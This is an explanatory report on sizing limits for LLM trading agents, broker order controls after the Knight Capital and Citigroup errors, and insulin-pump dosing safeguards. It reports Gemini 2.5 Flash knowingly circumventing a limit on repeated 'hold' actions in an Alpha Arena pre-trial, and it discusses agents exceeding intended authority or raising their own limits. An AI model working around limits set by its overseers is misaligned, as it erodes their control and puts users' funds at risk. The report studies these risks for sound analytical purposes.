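| Claude | 68%, 65% | 5.2×, 1.7× | $3.34 million, $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 63%, 62% | 6.1×, 1.1× | $2.76 million, $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 55%, 58% | 14.6×, 3.3× | $0.53 million, $1.30 million |

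The bets shrank by two thirds or more, while the accuracy of the picks hardly changed. Smaller bets turned Gemini's loss into a gain but cost Claude and ChatGPT money, since both had been picking well. Elm Wealth thinks these two may have become too cautious. However, the game has only 15 days, and at least Gemini played them much the same way each time, so repeating the game adds little evidence.

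Models also size their bets differently given the same opportunities. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models bet on soccer matches. Grok's stakes closely tracked its confidence. Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100. Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it placed its larger bets on outcomes the market had priced as unlikely, and those bets usually lost. In *KellyBench*, nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many then bet flat amounts or round numbers.

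### The same forecasts with different stakes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, held the forecasts fixed and varied the stakes. They studied Raven-Agent, a system that trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs q dollars and pays with probability p, the Kelly rule gives a stake of

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

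Under the Kelly formula, the stake on a 50-cent contract with a 60% chance of paying is 20% of the bankroll. In Raven-Agent, a language model estimates p, the probability that a contract pays, and ordinary software filters the trades and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. Wang and colleagues applied five trading rules to the system's archived forecasts and prices. A forecast's edge is p − q, the model's probability minus the market's price.

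| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on forecasts with an edge above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 stakes | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
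| Raven-Agent's filters, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The first two rules made the same trades and staked the same total of $580, but one lost $62 and the other lost $322. Proportional stakes put the most money where the model disagreed most with the market, which is where its forecasts were most often badly wrong. The forecasts were poor overall, with an average squared error of 0.329, while a forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance would score 0.25.

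This comparison is evidence against the exposure hypothesis, because sizing mattered even though both rules could lose at most $580. But a formula set the stakes in each case, so the comparison doesn't show that language models choose position sizes badly.

The gain from quarter-Kelly stakes is less certain than the loss from proportional ones. Both rules stake more when the edge is larger, but only the quarter-Kelly test used Raven-Agent's filters, which removed 16 trades. The Kelly formula also divides the edge by 1 − q, which moves money toward contracts the market already thinks likely to pay. Wang and colleagues didn't test Kelly stakes without the filters or proportional stakes with them, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

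The sample is also small. Dropping any single trade leaves the return between 12.7% and 19.0%, but the intervals are calculated as if the trades were independent, and contracts on related events can win or lose together. A larger replay of 132 trades gained 5.9% with flat stakes (interval −4.5% to +16.1%) and did not test quarter-Kelly stakes. The profit formula also leaves out fees, which is common in this research. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found explicit transaction costs in only 47 of 80 studies.

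When software calculates the stake, the model still influences it through its probability estimate. In March 2026, contracts that paid if crude oil stayed below $100 until the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and Raven-Agent estimated the chance of a payout at 82%. The Kelly formula turned that estimate into a stake of 72.5% of capital, or 18.1% after division by four. An overconfident forecast therefore produces an oversized bet, even though the model never sets the amount. Raven-Agent's software also places hard limits on each trade, the total in open positions and all contracts on the same event.

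A model can also lose money when it does not set the size of its trades. In *The Losing Winner* (2025), Jang, Kim and Zhang trained a small language model to predict whether the next day's Bitcoin market would be rising, falling or flat. Training made the model more accurate but lowered its return in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report that the most accurate version lost 14.8%, with a fixed rule turning its predictions into trades.

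The training reward counted every correct day equally. A trader who gains 1% on six days and loses 3% on four is right 60% of the time but loses about 6% overall. Here a proxy objective goes wrong in an agent that only chooses among three answers.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that runs trading platforms, has published a much larger record. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two fleets of agents. In the first, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency with users' real money for 21 days. In the second, users set up more than 500 agents to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a price with borrowed money. The findings on sizing come from the second fleet.

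A trader with a leverage of 5 uses $1,000 to control a $5,000 position, so a price move of about 20% against the trader would use up the whole $1,000. The exchange closes the position shortly before that point, which is called liquidation. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility, or how much its price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours.

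| Volatility group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

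Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile, so equal risk would have required leverage below 1 in the most volatile group. Instead, median leverage stayed at 5, and positions were generally larger in the more volatile groups. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% to 4.3% across the groups, though it was highest in the third. The quality of the agents' entries (what they bought or sold, and when) was about the same in every group, so Barton and colleagues attribute the worsening returns to sizing.

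Users' settings largely fixed the leverage, so the model didn't make all of these sizing decisions. Each step on a five-step risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4. When users named a leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84. A user who names one number for every market gets the same leverage in calm and volatile conditions. The model could have objected or adjusted the leverage, but this record can't show how it would have sized positions without such settings.

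Users' choice of strategy also affected liquidations. Trend-following agents set to the highest trading frequency held about 11% of the fleet's positions but accounted for 62% of its liquidations. Those with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

The laboratory also tried making the agents calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of their entries but still chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. The results give no sign that stating the distance helps. They don't prove that it does harm either, because the researchers suspect that agents stated it mainly when they were about to trade aggressively.

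The platform's own laboratory reported these results, though they are unfavorable. The second fleet lost money and won a smaller share of its trades than human traders did. Most of its accounts used paper money, and the simulation liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran the same model, Qwen3.7-plus, so other models might behave differently.

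Barton and colleagues also found that treating each position as independent made their own intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Widening the interval for Raven-Agent's quarter-Kelly return by the same factor would extend it well below zero.

### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 and the same prompt. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model calculated its own position size and leverage. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the contest, reports a leverage cap of 20 and lists the final returns.

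| Model | Return after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's, and still came first. Its win could easily be luck, since the trading lasted only 17 days. Qwen also made only 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on all of them. Smaller positions evidently don't protect an agent that trades constantly, just as moderate bets didn't protect the models that played the slot machine.

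The cap still allowed large positions. In one trade, with an account worth about $10,300, Claude bought $67,000 of Bitcoin at the maximum leverage of 20. It set an automatic exit to limit the loss to about $1,000, but a fall of only 1.5% in Bitcoin's price would have triggered it. The price rose, and the trade made a profit.

In the contest's early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 introduced leverage, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and tied each position's size to the model's stated confidence. But Nof1 found that a model's confidence seemed unrelated to how well it traded. Sizing positions by an unreliable signal is the same mistake that cost 55.5% in the Raven-Agent replay.

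In a later round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four parallel contests, one of which allowed high leverage. They lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg story that ThinkAdvisor republished in 2026, and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that the models tend to mistime trades, size positions incorrectly and trade too often. Neither Bloomberg nor Sina reports the losses for each contest, so the effect of the higher leverage is unknown.

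### Hard and instructed limits in trading

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of limit. Six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, another prediction market, for 57 days. The models couldn't borrow, and software outside them rejected any trade that would put more than 15% of the account into one market or spend more than the available cash. The prompt also included advice on sizing and risk. All six models lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%.

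The cap kept any single market from emptying an account, and the largest loss on one market was $928. But it didn't limit the total held across related markets. Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several correlated positions lost value at once. Seven positions at the 15% limit would use up the whole account, and most of the markets that settled during the experiment concerned the weather. Raven-Agent's limit on contracts tied to the same event is meant to address this problem.

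The cap also did not stop small losses from adding up. GPT-5.2 never lost more than $124 in a market where it held its position until the outcome, yet it lost 20.5% overall. A size limit can slow the losses of a model that picks badly, but it can't make the picks profitable. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's first trade in each market was the best predictor of its results, ahead of sizing.

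Zhang and colleagues worried that the cap would limit a model with a very good forecast, such as a 90% chance of a payout from a contract that costs 60 cents. The Kelly rule would stake 75% of capital on that contract. A trader who used quarter-Kelly stakes to allow for error would stake 19%, so the 15% cap would reduce that trader's stake by only about four percentage points.

Wang and colleagues cite *Prediction Arena* as evidence that only the hard limits held and that the models frequently ignored the advice in the prompt. The experiment doesn't measure how often the models followed that advice, and no group traded without the cap. It therefore shows that the software enforced its limits, but provides little evidence of how reliably models follow instructions.

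Other experiments show how limits set only by instruction can fail. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models were told to keep their bets within a fixed budget, but in three runs they overspent by about 0.2% because they added up their stakes wrongly. *KellyBench* recorded a much larger error. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for limiting its stakes but never managed to use it, and ended up accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on one soccer match. A hard cap like the one in *Prediction Arena* would have blocked that bet.

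A model can also get around a limit knowingly. In a trial before Alpha Arena, Nof1 let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose "hold" at most three times in a row. The model's reasoning included complaints about the limit, and it then issued an action for setting a trading plan before going back to holding. The limit applied to a type of action rather than to a size.

Instructions still affect how models size their trades, as Elm Wealth's book and the DXRG users' leverage settings show. Instructions are useful for changing typical behavior, but rare mistakes can still be large enough to ruin an account.

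Limits outside the model can fail too. On the DXRG platform, automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations. But in one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective exits.

A cap can also limit the wrong quantity. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) audits the safeguards of agents that trade options. It checks whether every order passes through a control that the agent cannot clear itself, like the checks the law requires of brokers. In one case, the agent could clear the only check on individual orders. It could also sell uncovered options if the account permitted it. Someone who sells a call option without owning the shares collects a fixed payment and must cover any rise in the share price, which has no upper limit. A cap on the number of contracts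 would not bound that loss, but a ban on uncovered sales would.

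## Order controls at brokers after Knight Capital and Citigroup

Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule in 2010, and UK brokers face similar duties. Regulators have published findings on two firms, Knight Capital and Citigroup, that traded far more than they intended. Neither case involved AI, and both firms were right about what to buy or sell and wrong only about the amount.

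### Millions of small orders at Knight Capital

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program took each customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a SMARS feature that Knight stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

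In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. On August 1, customers' orders activated Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million.

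Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of one order would not have stopped them. The effect was the same as splitting a large order to stay under the cap, though nobody intended it. Knight did have a cumulative cap, a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have ended the incident almost immediately.

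Knight relied on people watching a screen. The screen did not show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block an order. Staff had also received 97 automatic emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

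The excess size also changed the type of action, because selling shares one doesn't own is a short sale. The seller must mark the order as a short sale and arrange to borrow the shares, and Knight did neither for its unintended short sales. A control that allowed only ordinary sales would therefore also have had to check quantity.

### One enormous basket at Citigroup

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order form had one box for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of $444 billion.

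Because a price feed was down, the system used −1 as the unit price. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. The basket then passed through several controls.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
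| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It had sold $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the error and canceled the order, about 14 minutes after trading began. An index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

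Splitting the large order into small ones reduced the harm at Citigroup, because the algorithm released them gradually and people had time to react. It still sold about $100 million of shares a minute, while Knight accumulated roughly $150 million a minute in unwanted positions.

If the trader had instead made an error of type and bought the $58 million basket, Citigroup's position would have been wrong by $116 million, and a 4% price move against it would have cost less than $5 million. The actual error was much larger because nothing in the form kept the quantity near a normal value, as the no-ceiling hypothesis predicts. But the exposure hypothesis also fits, since the desk's permissions allowed enormous baskets. Neither case lets us compare errors of size and type under permissions that allow both to do equal harm.

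### Blocks that held and warnings that did not

Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. The hard blocks on single-stock orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares removed 58 orders worth a total of $248 billion. But the basket's 349 orders averaged only $1.3 billion, and if each had been just under $2 billion, they would have totaled almost $698 billion.

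The London desk's only limit on a whole basket was a soft block at $100 million. Its warning was one of 711 in a pop-up, and the trader could see 18 of them without scrolling. Because of the missing price data, the warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. The next screen showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

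Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that the same block in London would have stopped the entire trade. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have stopped it, but London applied that block only to orders that bypassed the algorithms. Within two weeks, Citigroup added both blocks and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

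A hard block must allow the largest legitimate trade, while a soft block can have a lower limit because staff can release a good order that triggers it. The $100 million warning was less than twice the size of the intended basket, but the $4 billion block is almost 70 times the basket's size. Stopping a mistaken $3 billion basket could still depend on someone reading a warning.

Traders also take frequent warnings less seriously. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a trader on the same desk who clicked through a warning in November 2020 and later said that traders often saw it. The warning was correct, because a software change had wrongly put price limits on the trader's orders. That year, internal reviewers found that managers of a related business didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks.

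FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends a stricter routine for US brokers, which FINRA oversees. Staff should follow written steps before releasing an order, record their reasons and have a supervisor review them separately. Staff can still override the control under this routine, but doing so is slower and easier to audit.

### What the rules require

The US market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. The broker chooses a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its controls must reject any order that would take the total above a threshold. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

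Other checks restrict the type of action. The broker must block orders for securities that a person may not trade, and only people it has authorized may use the system. The broker must review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule sets no dollar amounts. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers must use reasonable business judgment to set thresholds and be able to justify them. A broker may not let an excessive order reach the exchange and then try to cancel it. The running total needs to count only securities orders sent to exchanges and similar systems, so a customer can build up further exposure through futures or swaps without using up the threshold.

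The European counterpart is MiFID II, a set of EU rules on financial markets that UK regulators also apply. According to the FCA, MiFID II requires firms that use algorithmic trading to check the price, value and volume of trades before sending orders, limit the number of messages they send, and set limits on market and credit risk. Firms must also monitor trading in real time and have a "kill" function that cancels all unexecuted orders immediately.

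The controls would have had different effects in the two cases.

| Control | What it limits | Who may change it | Effect at Knight | Effect at Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | One order | The broker, not its customers | None, since each order was small | Stopped $248 billion |
| Maximum basket value | One basket | The firm, not an individual trader | None | Would have stopped everything as a hard block |
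| Share of a stock's daily volume | One order | The firm, not an individual trader | Probably none | Would have stopped everything as a hard block |
| Credit or capital threshold | A running total | The broker, not its customers | Would have stopped the orders early | Would have stopped most of the basket if it counted unexecuted orders |
| Duplicate-order check | Repeated orders in a short period | The broker, not its customers | Would have caught the repeated child orders | None, since the orders were for different stocks |
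| Message limit | A rate | The firm | Would have helped if set low enough | Caused most of the suspensions |
| Price-move limit | Trading after a price change | At Citigroup, the electronic execution desk | Could have stopped trading in some stocks | Suspended $2.4 billion of orders |

The running total is the only single limit that covers both failures, and only if it includes orders that have not yet traded. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but they did not include outstanding orders.

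The US rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

### Limits that people change, lose or work around

Under the US rule, the broker must have exclusive control of its financial limits. A customer can't raise its own threshold during the day, but the broker can raise it after blocking an order if it documents the reason. The rule doesn't by itself separate a firm's traders from whoever sets their limits.

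Citigroup had an internal approval process for this purpose, but its traders did not always follow it. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that between January 2020 and February 2021 they made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum trade value in a system that quotes prices to clients. A risk committee should have approved the changes, but the traders didn't know that. In March 2020 the electronic execution desk loosened the price-move limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the 2022 error. The old limit would have suspended more orders during that error.

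FINRA still finds brokers that have no approval process for changing limits during the day, or that fail to return temporarily raised limits to their earlier values. It also criticizes firms that exempt certain kinds of orders from the checks.

A limit can also disappear by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers turned off a redundant check, and a software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May, one client order set off about 600 orders a second, and Citigroup had generated 1,066,493 by the time its staff stopped them. An exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's own monitors depended on alerts from the disabled duplicate-order check.

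Traders also split orders for ordinary reasons. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to transfer shares, which required buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order, so Citigroup's staff divided it in two. The first part reached the closing auction, but the second part and the matching sale did not. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The firm then changed its software to help keep large trades within exchanges' limits.

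The exchange's cap limited each order but not the client's total. FINRA recommends that brokers also monitor the combined market effect of child orders over a short period.

### Applying the duties to AI agents

FINRA published its 2026 annual regulatory oversight report in December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, it was the first of these reports to discuss the risks of AI agents. FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority their users intended, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to harm investors or markets. It suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their actions. It doesn't propose separate limits for agents that choose trades and agents that set the size of trades.

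FINRA describes its rules as "technologically neutral", so a broker's existing duties apply when it uses an AI agent. The SEC staff's guidance requires the market access controls for all orders, whether a person enters them or a computer generates them. An AI agent's order would therefore have to pass the same thresholds as a human trader's.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post from January 2026, Greg Ruppert lists trade execution agents among the types of AI agents that brokers are beginning to explore. The post creates no new requirements. Brokers still most commonly use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them.

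MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading, as quoted by the FCA, includes a computer that decides, with little or no human involvement, whether to place an order or what its timing, price or quantity should be. An agent that sets only the quantity would therefore fall under the same rules as one that picks the trades. This is consistent with the exposure hypothesis, although the definition wasn't written to test it.

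The broker cases suggest two precautions for such agents. First, firms should treat a soft block that an agent can override as only an instructed limit. Software could read all 711 warnings in the Citigroup pop-up but might still proceed, much as some trading agents calculated their distance from liquidation and then kept the same position size. Second, to keep a limit hard, the firm must deny the agent permission to change it, even if the rule would let the firm's staff do so. An agent with a trader's permissions might otherwise be able to raise its own limits, as Citigroup's traders did.

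These controls also catch huge mistakes much better than they catch a modest bias in order size. An agent that sold $70 million of shares whenever $58 million was right would trigger neither the $100 million warning nor the $4 billion block. A hard block on baskets can stop deliberate orders as well as mistaken ones, and the FCA notes that such a block is useful against financial crime.

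## Insulin pumps and sepsis models that set a dose

A drug dose that is only a fifth too large can be dangerous, so medical software that sets doses needs protections beyond the hard blocks that brokers use. Automated insulin pumps already set doses at home, often while the patient sleeps. Models that set doses for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, have mostly stayed in research.

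### From sensor to pump

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which harms the body slowly, and can also cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough within hours to cause a seizure or death. An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and high glucose readings.

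An automated system combines the pump with an algorithm and a sensor under the skin. The sensor measures glucose every five minutes, the algorithm predicts how it will change, and the pump speeds up, slows down or stops. People have already chosen the type of action, delivering insulin, and the algorithm sets its size.

OpenAPS, an open-source project with thousands of users, publishes the rules its software follows, which involve no complicated machine learning. Its original algorithm, oref0, predicts glucose with the arithmetic that patients already use to calculate boluses:

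eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)

Insulin sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose. Insulin on board is the insulin still active in the body beyond the normal background supply.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL (milligrams per deciliter). The reading is a steady 200 and the target is 100. The algorithm raised the flow earlier, so 1 unit is still active in the body. The predicted glucose is 200 − 50 = 150, so the person needs one more unit. The normal flow at this hour is 0.5 units per hour, and adding a unit over the next 30 minutes would require a flow of 2.5 units per hour, but several limits apply.

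| Limit | Setting in this example | Highest flow it allows (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| The pump's own maximum | 3 units per hour | 3.0 |
| Three times the day's highest normal flow | Highest flow is 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Four times the current normal flow | Current flow is 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Maximum insulin on board | 1.5 units | 1.5 |

The maximum insulin on board allows only half a unit more, if we ignore what the body uses up in the meantime. Half a unit over 30 minutes is 1 unit per hour above the normal flow, so the algorithm outputs a rate of 1.5 units per hour. It recalculates when the next reading arrives.

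### How the limits work together

OpenAPS sets the maximum flow low enough that a patient can offset even the worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. The pump ignores any command above its own maximum. AndroidAPS, an Android app built on the same algorithms, has further limits fixed in its code. *OpenAPS features*, part of the app's manual, lists them: 2 units per hour for a child, 5 for a teenager, 10 for an adult, 12 for an insulin-resistant adult and 25 during pregnancy. The app relies on the patient type in its settings, so a parent who selected "adult" for a child would raise the limit fivefold.

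A maximum flow doesn't limit the total insulin delivered. If a faulty sensor kept reading 250 when glucose was really 120, a pump running at 2 units per hour would add 1.5 units an hour above the normal flow. Over three hours, that would be 4.5 extra units, enough to lower glucose by 225. The maximum insulin on board caps the extra insulin that has built up and not yet acted. If the cap is 1.5 units, that insulin can lower glucose by at most 75 once the flow returns to normal.

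This cap counts only active insulin, so the algorithm can give more as the body uses up earlier doses. A sensor that gave wrong readings for hours could therefore still cause an overdose. OpenAPS sets the maximum to zero by default, so the algorithm can hold insulin back and later replace it but cannot build up extra insulin unless the user raises the setting.

If glucose drops more than a set distance below the target range, 30 mg/dL by default, oref0 stops insulin delivery until glucose starts to rise. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so stopping works best when the cap has kept the amount of insulin still active in the body small.

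If readings are missing or contradictory, OpenAPS returns to the background flow that the patient and their doctors programmed in advance. Each change it issues lasts only about 30 minutes, so the pump returns to that flow even if the controller fails completely. The commercial Omnipod 5 has a similar mode, which starts after 20 minutes without sensor data and delivers no more than the programmed background insulin, according to Innolitics, a firm that publishes a database of US device clearances.

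### Why oref0 cannot give boluses

Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they will give one. OpenAPS therefore designed oref0 to change only the background flow. Repeated commands are much less dangerous when they set a rate to maintain than when they add an amount. If a bug sends "deliver 1 unit" 20 times, the patient gets 20 units, which could be fatal. If it sends "run at 2 units per hour for 30 minutes" 20 times, the pump still runs at 2 units per hour and keeps that rate a little longer. Knight Capital's software failed in the first way, by repeating small orders that each looked acceptable.

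Under this restriction, the background flow cannot replace a mealtime bolus. OpenAPS later developed oref1, which gives small automatic boluses. Before each one, it sets the background flow to zero for long enough to bring glucose back into range even if the meal stops digesting. It also checks the pump's records, and checks the reservoir's insulin level twice, in case a second controller has just given a dose.

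Each small bolus is at most a third of the insulin the patient seems to need. If two controllers dose at almost the same moment, the patient gets no more than two thirds. If the estimated need doesn't change, three doses deliver 70% of it and six deliver 91%. New readings arrive every five minutes to correct the estimate. AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features* describes a slightly different rule, which limits a bolus to the smallest of half the insulin required, the background insulin delivered in a set number of minutes, and the amount that can be added before insulin on board reaches its maximum.

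### What US regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for these algorithms in December 2019, when it authorized Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ. The rule, *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), covers software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. It sets no maximum dose, much as the US market access rule sets no dollar limit on orders.

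Manufacturers must provide clinical data from the kinds of patients who will use the controller and show that those patients can operate it safely. Treatment must remain safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when it receives data outside the expected range. The controller must record its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so that investigators can reconstruct an error. Unless the FDA makes an exception, the controller may use only sensors and pumps that the agency has cleared for this purpose.

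The same regulation covers a much narrower kind of device, defined in FDA's *Product Classification* as a controller that can only suspend and resume insulin. It can deliver no more insulin than the patient's own settings already allow, but it can still cause harm by stopping insulin for too long. US regulation thus groups systems that set a dose with systems that choose whether to deliver one, though it requires evidence suited to each device.

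Manufacturers still use this route for new products. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025, and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology. A 510(k) clearance requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, so neither decision implies that a new trial tested whether automated dosing works.

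### Two trials with different amounts of freedom

Control-IQ adjusts insulin around settings that the patient and doctor have entered. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, starts with only the patient's body weight. It sets every dose from the first day, and the user cannot change a dose or add one through the device. At meals, the user reports only whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, larger, or smaller. The iLet then immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates for the meal.

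Researchers have tested both Control-IQ and the iLet in randomized trials. A six-month trial compared Control-IQ with a pump and a glucose sensor. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, compared the iLet with patients' usual care plus a sensor for 13 weeks. "Time in range" is the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

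| | Control-IQ | Pump and sensor | iLet | Usual care and sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 112 | 56 | 219 | 107 |
| Time in range before the trial | 61% | 59% | 51% | 51% |
| Time in range during the trial | 71% | 59% | 65% | 54% |
| Severe low-glucose events | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system increased time in range by 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day, relative to its comparison group. Control-IQ also reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 13 minutes a day, while the iLet did not clearly change it.

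Severe events occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 under usual care. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't show that the iLet is more dangerous, but 13 events are too few to rule that out. Comparing the two trials also doesn't isolate the effect of giving an algorithm more freedom, because their patients began with different glucose control and 30% of the iLet's comparison group already used partly automated systems.

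A limit inside the iLet was too low for two children, who had long periods of high glucose even though the device was giving the maximum its algorithm allowed. They were prescribed a long-acting insulin to use alongside it. This made up the shortage, but the iLet's limits didn't cover the added insulin.

In March 2019, researchers running the Control-IQ trial found a software error that could stop insulin for up to several hours or cause an incorrect bolus when delivery restarted. They suspended the automatic mode for the 33 patients then using it, for a median of 14 days, until an update was ready. The error caused no serious harm, but it shows that a single fault can cause both too little and too much insulin to be delivered.

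More recent reviews mostly confirm the benefits. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, from 2025, combined seven randomized trials and found that time in range increased by 11.75 percentage points, but daytime low glucose did not fall significantly. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, also from 2025, combined four 13-week studies and reported better control with minimal increases in low glucose. Some of those studies may share patients, because Russell and colleagues also published separate results for adults and children.

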